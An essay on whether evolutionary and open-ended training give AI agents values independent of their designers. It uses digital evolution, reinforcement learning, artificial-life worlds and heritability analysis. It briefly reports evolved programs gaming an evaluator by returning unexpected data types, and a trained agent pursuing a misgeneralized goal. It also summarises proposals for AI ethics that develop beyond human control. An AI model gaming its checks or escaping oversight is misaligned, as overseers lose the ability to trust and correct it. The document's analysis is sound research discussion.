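# Does Open-Ended or Evolutionary Training Free an AI's Values from Its Designers' Choices?

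## How evolutionary and open-ended training work

Evolutionary training produces computer programs by copying, altering and selecting them over many generations, so no programmer has to write the finished program. The result may be a robot's controller, a mathematical construction or a simulated animal. Open-ended training is a wider family of methods meant to keep producing new results with no fixed final goal. Many of these methods are evolutionary, while others use different kinds of machine learning. In each case people build a process that then produces the agent, so some researchers hope the agent could hold values its makers did not choose. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how these processes work.

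### The evolutionary loop

Evolution needs copying, variation and selection, and a computer can supply all three. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains the idea with a legged robot. Suppose an engineer wants a stable gait. The computer starts with a set of random controllers, uses each one to drive the robot, and measures how far the robot walks before it falls. It copies the controllers that went farthest, makes small random changes to the copies, discards the rest and runs the test again. After enough rounds, all the controllers are descended from ones that happened to make the robot walk far, even though nobody specified how it should walk.

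AlphaEvolve, a coding system from Google DeepMind, runs the same loop on programs. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most of them and improved on it in several. The system keeps a population of programs that construct solutions or search for them. A large language model takes some of the better programs and rewrites parts of them, making sensible edits where older systems made random changes. An evaluator, usually a piece of code from the user, then runs each new program and scores it. In the puzzle the paper uses to introduce the method, the goal is to join 50 points with as many links as possible without making a triangle or a closed loop of four links, so the score would be the number of links minus a penalty for forbidden shapes. High-scoring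 programs become the parents of the next round.

### Fitness with and without a score

Distance walked and links counted are both explicit fitness functions, which are scores a designer writes to determine which candidates reproduce. Lehman and colleagues compare this selection to horse breeding, where the breeder chooses which animals to mate based on the breeder's own goal. The candidates cannot change how they are scored. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve, for example, cannot modify the user's evaluation function. But candidates sometimes earn a high score without solving the problem, for instance by returning an unexpected type of data that the function scores wrongly.

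Implicit fitness is reproductive success that follows from a world's rules for birth, death and resources, without a score. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, simulated populations of over 60,000 agents on a grid of up to a million cells, with each agent controlled by its own small neural network. An agent can rest, move, eat, attack or reproduce. Every action uses energy and water. An agent that runs short loses health, and at zero health it dies and drops whatever it was carrying. An agent that has gathered enough spare resources can produce a child, which starts life with a copy of the parent's network plus a little random noise. The code doesn't rank or reward the agents. Networks that gather resources well become common because the agents that carry them live long enough to reproduce. Bejjani and colleagues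 saw long foraging trips and predation arise this way.

The preference for implicit fitness has a long history in artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in computers. Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, quotes Thomas Ray, who built Tierra, an early world of self-copying programs. Ray argued that under a predetermined rule of selection, organisms are "not free to invent their own fitness functions", and the simulation comes to a dead end. Taylor also records the objection that a programmer always has to design some part of how reproduction works. In the grid world, for example, the builders decided how much biomass a body needs, how quickly energy regrows and what damage old age does.

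Some systems fall between explicit and implicit fitness, which are probably better seen as the ends of a range than as two categories. In Avida, a successor to Tierra, programs copy themselves, but they copy faster when they perform computations from a list that the experimenter wrote.

### Reward, and what an agent learns to pursue

Evolution changes a population across generations, while reinforcement learning changes a single agent within its lifetime. The agent observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the expected total reward.

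It is debatable how much of the ordinary idea of a goal this captures. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that all of what people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of such a number. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out the conditions that goals must meet for this claim to hold.

Researchers can put learning inside evolution, and then fitness and reward are separate things. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard treatment. A fitness function scores an agent's whole life. A reward function tells the agent, moment by moment, what to learn from. The best reward function is the one that makes a learning agent fittest:

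best reward function = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one lifetime, in which an agent learns with reward function r in an environment drawn at random from some range. F(h) is the fitness of that lifetime, and E is the average over such lifetimes. The reward function r need not resemble the fitness function F. As evidence, Singh and colleagues note that hungry rats will under some conditions explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and that children explore very soon after birth, too early to have learned that exploring leads to food. They argue that exploration helped ancestors to reproduce, so evolution made it rewarding in its own right.

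An agent can also learn to pursue a goal that differs from the one its reward specifies. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) describes a mouse that is rewarded for finding cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to find cheese or to go to the corner, and for most of training nobody could tell which. If the cheese later moves, a corner-seeking mouse will run skilfully to the wrong place. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent stays competent in a new setting but acts as if it had a different goal from the intended one.

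Training can miss this problem when the mazes that reveal it are rare. Suppose each maze gives a return between 0 and 1, and one maze in a thousand has its cheese outside the corner. A mouse that always takes the best route to the corner then has an average return at most 0.001 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible average may well produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result for standard training, with any margin of error in place of 0.001. The reward in this example was correct throughout, so wording it better would not have helped.

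### Open-ended search

Open-ended search is meant to keep producing new, learnable results without a fixed final goal. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes these results as new, interesting and increasingly complex. Other researchers define novelty and learnability formally, relative to an observer.

Researchers usually want open-endedness because the route to a difficult invention often passes through steps that do not look like progress. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives the example of neural networks, whose potential was unclear to AI researchers for many years. A search that kept only the best performers of the day could easily have dropped them. Biological evolution is the other standard example, because it produced human intelligence without any rule that selected for intelligence as such. Some researchers make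 much stronger claims. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), which surveys recent arguments, reports that Hughes and colleagues think artificial superintelligence requires open-endedness, and that Genewein and colleagues think a suitable open-ended search would produce steadily stronger general performance.

The system of Zhang and colleagues illustrates current practice. Each agent is a program that can rewrite itself, including the part that does the rewriting. New versions go into a growing archive. The chance that a version becomes a parent rises with its performance and falls with the number of working children it already has, so a middling program can still become the ancestor of a good one. Variants of the system without this exploration made little or no progress. People still fixed the tasks, the evaluation method, the underlying language model and, in the main experiments, the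 rule for choosing parents. The term "open-ended" describes the stream of new programs and indicates fairly little about how much of the process people set.

### Three levels

Ecoffet and colleagues use separate terms for what a designer wants, what a system selects for and what an agent pursues, which can differ. The *ideal objective* is what the designer hopes the whole process will produce, such as a useful robot or a general intelligence, along with the unstated wish that it do no harm. The *explicit incentives* are the selection or training pressures the system actually applies. *Agent incentives* are what the resulting agents pursue, a term they use for agents that can learn.

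The term "explicit incentive" can mislead, because an incentive can count as explicit without a written score. In the grid world of Bejjani and colleagues, for example, the pressure to survive and reproduce is an explicit incentive, although fitness there is implicit.

In conventional training, the explicit incentive is nearly always a direct translation of the ideal objective. For example, someone who wants an accurate image classifier trains it for accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentive is closer to a guess about which conditions will eventually produce what the designer hopes for. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy or an organisation that funds research, both of which have real influence over the results but do not specify them.

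Human evolution is their case study. Natural selection favoured whatever led to survival and reproduction, but very few people organise their lives around leaving as many descendants as possible. They want food, sex and company, which in ancestral conditions tended to result in surviving children. Couples who use contraception satisfy the desire for sex while preventing the reproduction that explains why the desire exists. Appetites that once aided survival can now also work against it. Ecoffet and colleagues note that in rich countries obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the safety of open-ended agents, makes the same point using the taste for sugar.

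The example is a good one for the gap between explicit incentives and agent incentives, but it supports less than it may seem to. Selection still explains why people have these desires, even though the desires do not match its criterion. An agent can therefore depart from the pressure that formed it and yet owe nearly everything it wants to that pressure. Evolution also had no designer. Ecoffet and colleagues fill the vacant top level by treating evolution as if its aim had been beneficial general intelligence, which is reasonable for an analogy. It does mean that human history holds no record of what becomes of a designer's intention, because there was none. (They also argue that people can rise above what selection favoured, which is a separate and more ambitious claim.)

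### What "values" means for a simulated agent

For agents as simple as these, "values" has to refer to something an experimenter can measure. There are two workable candidates.

One is the set of weights in an inherited reward function. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, simulated prey and predators that learn by reinforcement. At each step an animal's reward is:

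reward = w_eat × items eaten + 0.01 × w_act × effort + 0.1 × w_prey × nearness of prey + 0.1 × w_pred × nearness of predators

Effort is the force of the animal's movement as a fraction of the maximum, and nearness runs from 0, when the sensors detect nothing, to 1 on contact. The four weights pass from parent to child with random changes. Animals do not inherit learned behaviour; each newborn starts with a random network. Birth and death depend on energy and age, so no score selects the weights directly. A prey animal with a strongly negative w_pred receives a penalty whenever a predator comes close, which pushes it to learn to avoid predators. Kanagawa and Doya call this fear. If the weight is positive, learning pushes the animal towards predators. These weights are values in a fairly literal sense, because they determine what counts as good or bad for the animal before it learns anything.

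The other candidate is a preference that stays stable across settings. It is the only one available for the agents in the grid world, which have no reward function, and it is the more informative one for the mouse, because an observer could not infer the mouse's habit of running to corners from its reward for cheese. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such preferences exist in simple agents. They trained 108 agents in small mazes, each to reach one object of a given colour and shape, or one object and later another. Then they placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs with 100 trials per pair. Although training had never rewarded a choice between two objects, a single score per object for each agent predicted which of two objects it would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back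 from the fitting.

The agents' preferences also reflected their training history. Agents kept some attraction to features of their first goal after training on a second one, and when the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. Shape usually influenced preferences more than colour, which fits earlier findings about the type of neural network that Brown and Young used. Their choice of network may therefore have led the agents to favour shape, though no one intended this.

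An agent's weights, which show what learning pushes it towards, can differ from its preferences, which show what it does. An animal may inherit a large weight on food but die before it learns to find any, and animals with identical weights may acquire different habits in different surroundings.

Both leave out most of what people mean when they talk about their own values. People give reasons for a value and sometimes hold to it against their desires. They pick up values from one another, argue about them and extend them to new cases. A negative w_pred also doesn't imply that a simulated animal feels anything when a predator approaches, since "fear" here is the name of a negative number. A person who is afraid of spiders can decide that the fear is silly and try to get over it, but the prey animal keeps the w_pred it was born with, and its network receives no information about that number.

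## The claim, and five things it could mean

Kanagawa and Doya let mutation and survival determine how strongly each of their prey animals would avoid predators. This might suggest that the resulting fear is the animals' own, or at least not Kanagawa and Doya's. Several researchers hope that advanced AI systems will likewise form values that people did not give them. Most of these researchers ask for less than complete independence, though, and a value could be "free" of its designer in at least five ways.

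### What supporters propose

Emergent Machine Ethics is probably the most developed proposal. Hiroshi Yamakawa of the University of Tokyo and colleagues are building this research programme to study ethical norms that form through interaction among AI systems, people and hybrids of the two. In earlier machine ethics, people usually specified the norms in advance. In *Strategic Approaches to Guiding Superintelligence Ethics*, Yamakawa and Hayashi (2024) asked whether a superintelligence could come to care about life on Earth after it had left human control. They objected that current alignment methods impose human intentions and values, and looked for ethics that might form beyond those limits. Yet they also proposed "superintelligent ethics induction", meaning deliberate steps to make an altruistic superintelligence more likely.

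In *Emergent Machine Ethics*, Yamakawa and Endo (2025) argue that human supervision cannot keep pace with AI capabilities and that a fixed set of values cannot follow changes in what people care about. They would therefore let norms develop among AI systems, drawing partly on the company Softmax's idea of organic alignment, which models cooperation among AIs on cooperation among living cells. They would use game theory to identify stable norms, meaning those that persist in a population even when a few members behave differently. People and AI systems would also assess one another's conduct, without a central supervisor.

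People would play a substantial part in this plan, beginning with what Yamakawa and Endo call "value injection". They would use imitation learning, in which a system copies human behaviour, and inverse reinforcement learning, in which it infers a reward function from behaviour. Ordinary alignment research uses the same methods, but Yamakawa and Endo want these methods to supply starting conditions, after which the ethics would develop without permanent control. They also think well-chosen limits on computing power and communication could guide the systems towards cooperation. Even then, they hope the systems will converge on cooperative norms but acknowledge that this may not happen.

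In January 2026 the programme shared a workshop in Singapore with researchers in formal methods, who specify ethical rules and verify that a system follows them. In *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop*, Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues wanted the two approaches "working in tandem". The *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics* also calls them complementary, and says that the researchers who study emergence aim to describe how norms form without judging them. That descriptive work may well be neutral about which norms appear, but the programme as a whole isn't, since its purpose is a society in which people and AIs can live together.

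*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) has a similar combination of aims. It expresses hope for a superintelligence with an "inherently altruistic and moral nature", and proposes trying to achieve this by ensuring that it develops a sense of self and a capacity for empathy. It also states that people have a duty to shape the mechanisms and behaviour of such a system, so even an inherently moral machine would be one that people had set up to become moral.

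Ecoffet and colleagues go further, and think it may be desirable for evolved agents to transcend the incentives of the search that produced them. They compare this to human reason, which selection favoured because it helped people survive, and which people later used to question their own desires. They list love, justice and creativity among the pursuits that a society focused on maximising reproduction would discard as inefficient. The contrasting case is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence that turns the planet into paperclips even though it is fully able to understand how trivial its goal is. An agent that could question its incentives might do better. It would escape the selection pressure, but Ecoffet and colleagues still expect the designer to influence the outcome. They suggest trying many combinations of selection pressures and worlds to find reliable ways to steer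 it.

Researchers in artificial life tend to make a claim about objectives. *TerraLingua* (2026) presents a simulated world of language-model agents with no "pre-specified objectives", in which the agents shape their own activity and can invent conventions through the texts they produce. The paper contrasts this with systems that prompt a model to explore, which it says build in an agenda. Leaving out the objective removes one way for human preferences to enter, although the language models have already absorbed a great deal from human writing. Taylor wants virtual worlds with as few restrictions as possible on what can evolve, but accepts that a designer who hopes for human-like intelligence may sensibly give up some of that freedom and build in mechanisms that favour learning, memory and communication.

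None of these researchers says that evolved values would be entirely independent of the people who built the system. But that claim is easy to construct from what they do say, and there is a real argument for it.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody writes the agents' values.
2. The values that evolve differ from the criterion that selected the agents.
3. A value that nobody wrote, and that differs from the selection criterion, is not the designer's.
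4. So the agents' values are free of the designer's preferences.

The claim that nobody writes the values is often true, but sometimes only partly. In the grid world of Bejjani and colleagues, for example, no rule requires agents to hunt. Kanagawa and Doya, however, wrote the reward formula themselves and let evolution set its weights. Their prey could evolve to like or dislike being near a predator, but not to like symmetry, because the formula has no term for it.

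Evolved values also often differ from the selection criterion, as human use of contraception shows. They don't have to differ, since agents selected for gathering food could evolve to value gathering food. But suppose both premises hold in some system.

The conclusion still depends on premise 3, which connects the earlier premises about the program and the agents to what the designer wanted. A simple case shows that premise 3 is false as it stands. A designer who wants agents that share food builds several worlds and lets hunger and age determine which agents reproduce. Sharing evolves reliably in one world, so the designer keeps it and deletes the rest. Nobody wrote a value of sharing into the agents, and within each world they were selected only for survival and reproduction. But because the designer chose which world to keep, the remaining population shares food because the designer wanted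 it to.

Ordinary language models raise the same difficulty. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, points out that people rely on most of their values without being aware of them, so no programmer could write them all down. Language models still pick up human values from the text they train on and from people's ratings of their answers. Users then add further selection pressure, because the systems that last are the ones people find useful. If being unwritten were enough to free values from designers' choices, a commercial chatbot's values would already be largely free. Heylighen concludes that current AI has "acquired preferences" but lacks the "inherent values" of living things.

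Premise 3 is partly plausible, since nobody would say that an economy's regulator invented every product on sale. Ecoffet and colleagues' comparison of a designer to a regulator is fair when the regulator sets general rules and has no view about which products should appear. It is much less persuasive when a government subsidises wheat and farmers grow wheat as a result. A defender could restrict the premise to hands-off designers, but would then have to say which facts about a designer make a value free, and there are several candidates.

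### Five senses of "free"

A value is *unwritten* if nobody put it into the system as a reward, a rule or an instruction. Anyone with access to the code and the training data can check this, at least in principle. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) describes this as one of the main differences between open-ended systems and ordinary alignment problems, since no one specifies an open-ended system's values as objectives and they emerge from the dynamics of the whole process. The paper also warns that designers may encode their own values in that process incorrectly, so that the system systematically favours results they did not want. So on the paper's account, an unwritten value can still come from something a designer put in.

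A value is *unforeseen* if the designer did not expect it. This is a fact about the designer's knowledge, which can change while the agents stay the same. If the designer reruns the program with the same seed, the same value evolves, but now the designer expects it. It would be strange if the agents lost their freedom as a result, though surprise can be good evidence that nobody planned a value.

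A value is *unwanted* if the designer would prefer the agents not to have it. Many evolved values will be neither wanted nor unwanted, because the designer never considered them. Unwanted results can depend heavily on what people did. Ecoffet and colleagues mention "killer bees", which came from an attempt to increase honey production. The corner-seeking mouse is another example, because its trainers kept putting the cheese in the corner.

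A value is *independent of design choices* if it would have evolved just as often had the designer built the system differently. This is the most demanding causal claim of the five, and establishing it takes experiments with many runs, because reading the code or interviewing the designer can't show what would have evolved in a different system. A value can be independent whether or not the designer wanted it. For example, agents that can starve will probably evolve an attraction to food in almost any world, so that value may be independent of most design choices, even though every designer expects it and most want it.

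Finally, a value may be *the agent's own*, which depends on how the agent relates to the value, however the value arose. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes a working test for moral values, under which an AI has its own ethics when it can derive moral principles for itself, form intentions based on them, and revise them when it finds inconsistencies. Lu leaves open whether full moral agency requires anything more, such as consciousness.

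Lu doesn't count training by reward in a designed environment as moral reflection. The example is a military drone that gets better at sparing medics during simulated combat. The training strengthens whatever earns more points, and the drone never examines a moral framework. Evolution in a designed world doesn't seem to count as moral reflection either, since selection makes some dispositions more common without any agent having thought about them. An agent that evolved there could still meet Lu's conditions if it later acquired the ability to reason about its principles, because the conditions are about what an agent can do, and only indirectly about how it came to be able to do it. Lu requires more than principles supplied from outside, but a designer can build the conditions for reasoning without supplying its conclusions.

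Heylighen means something different from Lu by an inherent value, and evolution looks more promising as a way to produce values of Heylighen's kind. An organism has to keep itself alive, and natural selection has given it internal signals, such as taste and pain, that stand in for threats to its survival. An agent that evolved in a world where it could starve would resemble an organism in this respect more than a chatbot does. But Heylighen also traces domination to competition for resources under natural selection, so agents with inherent values might be much more inclined to dominate than agents with acquired ones.

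### Influence without preference

Suppose a designer simulates a small world because a large one would take too much computing time. In the small world, agents keep meeting the same neighbours, and they evolve to cooperate. In a large one, they would mostly have met strangers and cheated them. The designer's choice has influenced the agents' values, although the designer did not base it on any preference about what agents should value.

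A choice has causal influence on values if a different choice would have changed which values evolve, or how often. To transmit a preference, the designer must also want the agents to have a particular value and make the choice because it seems likely to produce that value, and the choice must then help produce it. The designer who kept the world where sharing evolved meets all of these conditions, but the designer with the small grid does not.

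A well-known simulation is a real case of influence that probably involved no such preference. In 1992 Nowak and May simulated the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. They placed players on a grid, had each play its neighbours, and then gave each cell the strategy of the highest scorer nearby. Cooperators and defectors persisted together indefinitely, in striking patterns. All the cells updated at the same moment, which is a natural way to program a grid.

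Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, repeated the experiment and changed the timing. They started with a single defector in the middle of a 99 by 99 grid of cooperators. With simultaneous updating they reproduced the mixture of strategies, which was still there after 217 generations. When they updated at most one player at a time, at the same average rate, every player was defecting within about a hundred generations. This happened whenever the starting population contained at least one defector. When they let players act on out-of-date scores, longer delays left more cooperation in the end.

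These players have fixed strategies and nothing that deserves to be called a value. Still, the case shows how much a technical setting can affect the outcome. Huberman and Glance questioned simultaneous updating because few natural populations have a clock that makes everyone act at once, so biologists might learn little about real cooperation from the patterns. There is no sign that Nowak and May chose simultaneous updating to favour cooperators.

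The effect of the setting also varies from game to game. It reverses in the snowdrift game, where cooperating is the best reply to a defector. EvoLudo's *Cooperation in structured populations*, an online tutorial, reports that for players who cooperate with some probability, spatial structure helps cooperation only when players update one at a time, and hinders it when they update together. In the traveller's dilemma, where two players claim compensation and the lower claim earns a bonus, *Evolution of Cooperation in Spatial Traveler's Dilemma Game* reports very similar results for both methods. A programmer choosing between the two methods could not have worked out the consequences from general principles, and would have had to run the simulation.

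Influence can turn into preference without any change to the code. A researcher might try both kinds of updating and choose simultaneous updating because they dislike the world where everybody defects. Their rule would be the same one Nowak and May used, but it would now carry a preference. Inspecting the program therefore can't reveal whether a design choice transmits a preference, because that depends on why the designer made it.

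Some cases fall in between. A designer might learn that a convenient setting makes agents more selfish, but keep it because changing it would be expensive. The designer did not choose the setting for its effect on values, but has accepted that effect and can no longer honestly call it an accident. Such cases will probably become more common as designers learn more about what their systems produce.

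### A lottery, a dog breeder and a parent

Three people who shape the values of others show how far the five senses can come apart.

| Is the value... | Designer who draws lots | Dog breeder | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| unwritten? | No | Yes | Mostly |
| unforeseen? | Yes, until the draw | No | Partly |
| unwanted? | Possibly | No | Sometimes |
| independent of that person's choices? | No | No | Rarely |
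| the agent's own? | No | Not in the reflective sense | It can be |

The first designer lists a hundred possible values, draws one by lottery and writes it into an agent. The random draw frees the choice from the designer's preferences, but the agent gains nothing, because it is no more able to question this value than if the designer had chosen it on purpose. The designer also wrote the list, and so determined everything the agent could have valued. Similarly, no one prefers one random mutation to another, but the designer of an artificial world decides which parts of an agent can mutate and what numbers they start with.

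A breeder who wants docile dogs only chooses which animals mate. The breeder writes nothing into their DNA and may not know which genes make a dog docile. Ecoffet and colleagues note that breeding turned wolves into friendly and useful dogs, and that breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. They cite this as evidence that people can reshape the products of an open-ended process. Breeding is also the clearest evidence that unwritten values can still depend on a designer's choices, since the breeder's preference passes into the animals entirely through selection. An explicit fitness function can also pass on a designer's preference if the designer writes it with a particular value in mind.

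The dog's friendliness is real, and in a loose sense it is the dog's own, because the dog is not obeying an instruction when it greets someone. But the dog cannot ask whether being friendly is a good idea, and Lu's test requires that ability.

A child's values usually depend heavily on upbringing. Parents choose where the child lives and what behaviour to praise, often with definite hopes about the result. A child who grows up honest in an honest household may later think hard about honesty and keep it. Most people would say the value is now the child's own, even though the parents passed it on. If that is right, an agent's values could be its own even if someone wrote them, wanted them and made choices that shaped them.

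Comparing the designer of an artificial world to a parent understates the designer's control. Parents do not choose how their child's brain works, and the child also learns from friends, teachers and strangers whom the parents do not control. A designer may set the agent's learning rule, its surroundings and the kinds of company it can keep. The comparison cannot settle whether that much control undermines the agent's ownership of its values.

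### How to test for independence

Of the five senses, independence lends itself best to experiment. Treat the evolved value as a function of the design and the seed:

V = f(d, s)

Here V is some measured value, such as whether a population evolves to share food, d is the design and s is the seed. An ordinary simulation gives the same V whenever d and s are the same. Changing s shows how much the result varies by chance under one design, and changing d shows what the design does. V is independent of the design, over some set of designs, if

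P(V | d) = P(V | d′) for every pair of designs d and d′ in the set

where P(V | d) is the distribution of values across seeds when the design is d.

Geneticists face a similar problem when they ask how genes and environment affect a trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with a thought experiment about two students, one 6 feet 2 inches tall and the other 4 feet 2 inches. An experimenter clones both, raises each clone in the other student's environment, and sees how tall the clones grow. No one could do this to students, but a programmer can easily copy a simulated population into a different world. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a related experiment, in which a search runs for a fixed period and then splits into copies with different seeds. If the copies end up very different, events after the split mattered a great deal.

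Suppose that 9 of 10 runs evolve sharing under design A and 2 of 10 do so under design B. Give each run a score of 1 if sharing evolves and 0 if it does not. The variance of such scores is p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of runs that score 1. Across all 20 runs p is 11/20, or 0.55, so

total variance = 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475

The averages for the two designs are 0.9 and 0.2. Each lies 0.35 away from the overall average of 0.55, so

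variance between designs = 0.35² = 0.1225

The remaining 0.125 is the average variance among runs of the same design, which is 0.09 under A and 0.16 under B. Differences between designs therefore account for about 49% of the variance (0.1225 / 0.2475), and differences between seeds account for the other 51%.

Ten runs per design is a small sample, but a gap this large is unlikely to be luck. Assigning the 11 sharing results to the 20 runs at random would produce a gap at least this large about once in 180 tries. Sharing almost certainly depends on whether the designer picked A or B. The calculation doesn't explain why the designer picked one of them, so it is evidence that the designer's choice influenced sharing, but not evidence of what the designer preferred.

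The 49% also depends on which designs are compared. Suppose that sharing evolves in 8 of 10 runs under design C and in none under design D. Comparing A with C puts 2% of the variance between designs, while comparing A with D puts 82% there. With ten runs each, even two identical designs would show a share of about 5% on average through luck in the seeds, so the 2% is no evidence that the choice between A and C matters. Researchers may therefore conclude that the design hardly affects values or almost entirely determines them, depending on whether they try small or drastic changes.

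*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin 2006, first published in 1974) made this point about genes and environments. Shares of variance are a "local analysis" because they depend on which genotypes and environments are in the sample. *How heritability can mislead* (Taylor 1997) gives an example with four varieties in four environments. Heritability, the share of variance that goes with differences between varieties, is 11% over the full set, 74% for one selection of two varieties and two environments, and 20% for another, although the underlying relations between variety, environment and trait are the same throughout.

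Lewontin also explains why we shouldn't read the 49% as meaning that a value is 49% the designer's and 51% the product of chance. If two people lay bricks, we can count how many each one laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask what fraction of the wall each built. Design and seed combine in the second way, and both are necessary in any single run that evolves sharing.

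Lewontin also warns that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation. If design A is paired with a design E under which half the runs evolve sharing, the overall fraction of runs that evolve sharing is 0.7, and the total variance is 0.21. If the designer then uses E for every run, the design no longer varies, but the total variance rises to 0.25, so fixing the design does not necessarily make the agents' values more predictable.

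The share of variance between designs can entirely miss some kinds of dependence. For example, the evolved weight on food might be 0.5 in every run under one design, but 0 in half the runs and 1 in the other half under another. The averages are equal, so none of the variance lies between the designs, even though the two designs never produce the same weight. The test therefore compares whole distributions. The measurement also has to mean the same thing in both worlds. If food in one of them comes only in pieces too small to divide, a lack of sharing there is little evidence of what the agents value.

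The organism that starts the population is also part of the experimenters' design, and it is the easiest part to overlook. Ecoffet and colleagues mention that Tierra began with a self-copying program written by hand. Wagenaar and Adami, in *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, measured how long a population's past continues to affect it by evolving clones of populations of digital organisms and moving them to new environments. The clones adapted quickly, but their history still had a significant effect on their fitness, especially when the new environment resembled the old one.

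A bacterial population's ancestry can affect its fitness more than adaptation does. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* describes an experiment in which four natural strains, and versions of each with one of three added mutations, evolved for 2,000 generations in each of four environments. In two of those environments, differences between the original strains contributed more to final fitness than adaptation did. Chance differences between replicate populations were generally small and not statistically significant.

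Both experiments measured fitness, so they bear on values only by analogy. But they suggest how a test for independence could go wrong. A researcher might vary the climate, the food supply and the size of the world, find that the same values evolve every time, and conclude that the designer's choices make no difference. But if every run began with the same handwritten ancestor, the values might have come from that ancestor.

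## Worlds with no stated goal: selection through the rules of survival

A simulation without a fitness function can still favour some kinds of agent over others, because its builders must decide what keeps an agent alive and what lets it reproduce. It is less clear whether those decisions amount to a selection criterion set by the builders. Researchers have changed the rules of several artificial worlds, sometimes one at a time, and their results show how much the rules affect what evolves.

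Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, distinguished two kinds of adaptation. *Extrinsic adaptation* has an explicitly specified goal, as in most machine learning. *Intrinsic adaptation* has no such goal, and what counts as an improvement shifts as the population changes. Their model was meant to show intrinsic adaptation. Simulated bugs live on a 128 by 128 grid where heaps of food appear at random. Each bug inherits a table that sets how far and in which direction it moves, based on the food it senses nearby, and nothing in the model scores these tables.

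Bedau and Packard also list the numbers that a user must set before a run. In their experiments a bug paid 10 units of food per time step for staying alive and another 10 for each unit of distance it moved. It could eat at most 50 units in a mouthful, and it needed a store of 1,000 to reproduce on its own. If a bug takes one mouthful per time step, the most it can gain in a step is

gain = 50 − 10 − 10 × distance moved

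which falls to zero at a distance of four. The tables allow moves of up to fifteen, but a bug that made such moves all the time would starve. Halving the tax on movement would raise the break-even distance to eight. Bedau and Packard never wrote that bugs should stay near home, but the prices they set make constant roaming a losing habit.

In simple cases we can write the implicit fitness of such a world as a formula.

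### From birth and death to a ranking

Suppose an agent has the same probability b of producing a child at every time step, and the same probability h of dying. It lives for 1/h steps on average, so

expected offspring = b × (1/h) = b/h

A cautious type stays near shelter. Its birth probability is 0.010 and its death probability is 0.005, so it has 2.0 offspring on average. A bold type ranges further and finds more food, but it also meets more predators. Its birth probability is 0.024 and its death probability is 0.010, so it has 2.4 offspring on average, and it spreads. The designer then makes the predators more dangerous, which raises the bold type's death probability to 0.022. Its expected offspring fall to 1.09, and the cautious type takes over, even though the program contains no instruction to be cautious.

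No population can keep growing in a finite world, so the designer also needs a rule for crowding, and that rule can change which type wins. Suppose the bold type's death probability is 0.015, which gives it 1.6 offspring. One rule cuts everyone's birth probability by the same percentage as the world fills up. The cautious type can lose half its births before it starts to shrink, but the bold type can lose only 37.5%, so the cautious type wins. Another rule adds the same amount to everyone's probability of death. The bold type can tolerate an extra 0.009 per step and the cautious type only 0.005, so the bold type wins. A programmer might choose either rule because it was easier to code.

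### Tierra and the sharing of processor time

In Tierra, Thomas Ray's world of self-copying programs, the resources are computer memory and processor time. Ray began each run with a single 80-instruction program that he had written by hand to debug the simulator (Ray 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*). The program finds its beginning and end by searching for marker patterns, and calculates its length from their positions. It allocates a block of memory of that length and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. Then it divides, and the copy starts to run separately. The program executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 to make each later one.

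The creatures share one region of memory, usually 60,000 instructions long, which Ray called the soup. Only the creature that owns a block can write to it, but any creature can read and run its neighbours' code. The system flips bits at random across the soup, and at a higher rate during copying, so some children differ from their parents.

A component called the reaper starts killing creatures when the soup is about 80% full. It takes them from the top of a queue, which newborns join at the bottom. Errors can move a creature up the queue, and successfully executing either of two difficult instructions can move it down. The chance of death therefore rises with age, and creatures with faulty code tend to die sooner.

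Another component, the slicer, gives each creature a turn on the processor. Ray could make the length of the turn depend on the length of the program:

turn length ∝ (program length)^p

Ray called p the slicer power. Copying time is roughly proportional to length, so a creature's reproduction rate is roughly proportional to its length raised to the power p − 1. If all turns are equal (p = 0), a program of 40 instructions copies itself about twice as often as one of 80. At p = 1 they copy themselves at about the same rate, and at p = 2 the longer program does so about twice as often. Ray wrote that the power "determines if selection favors large or small creatures, or is size neutral".

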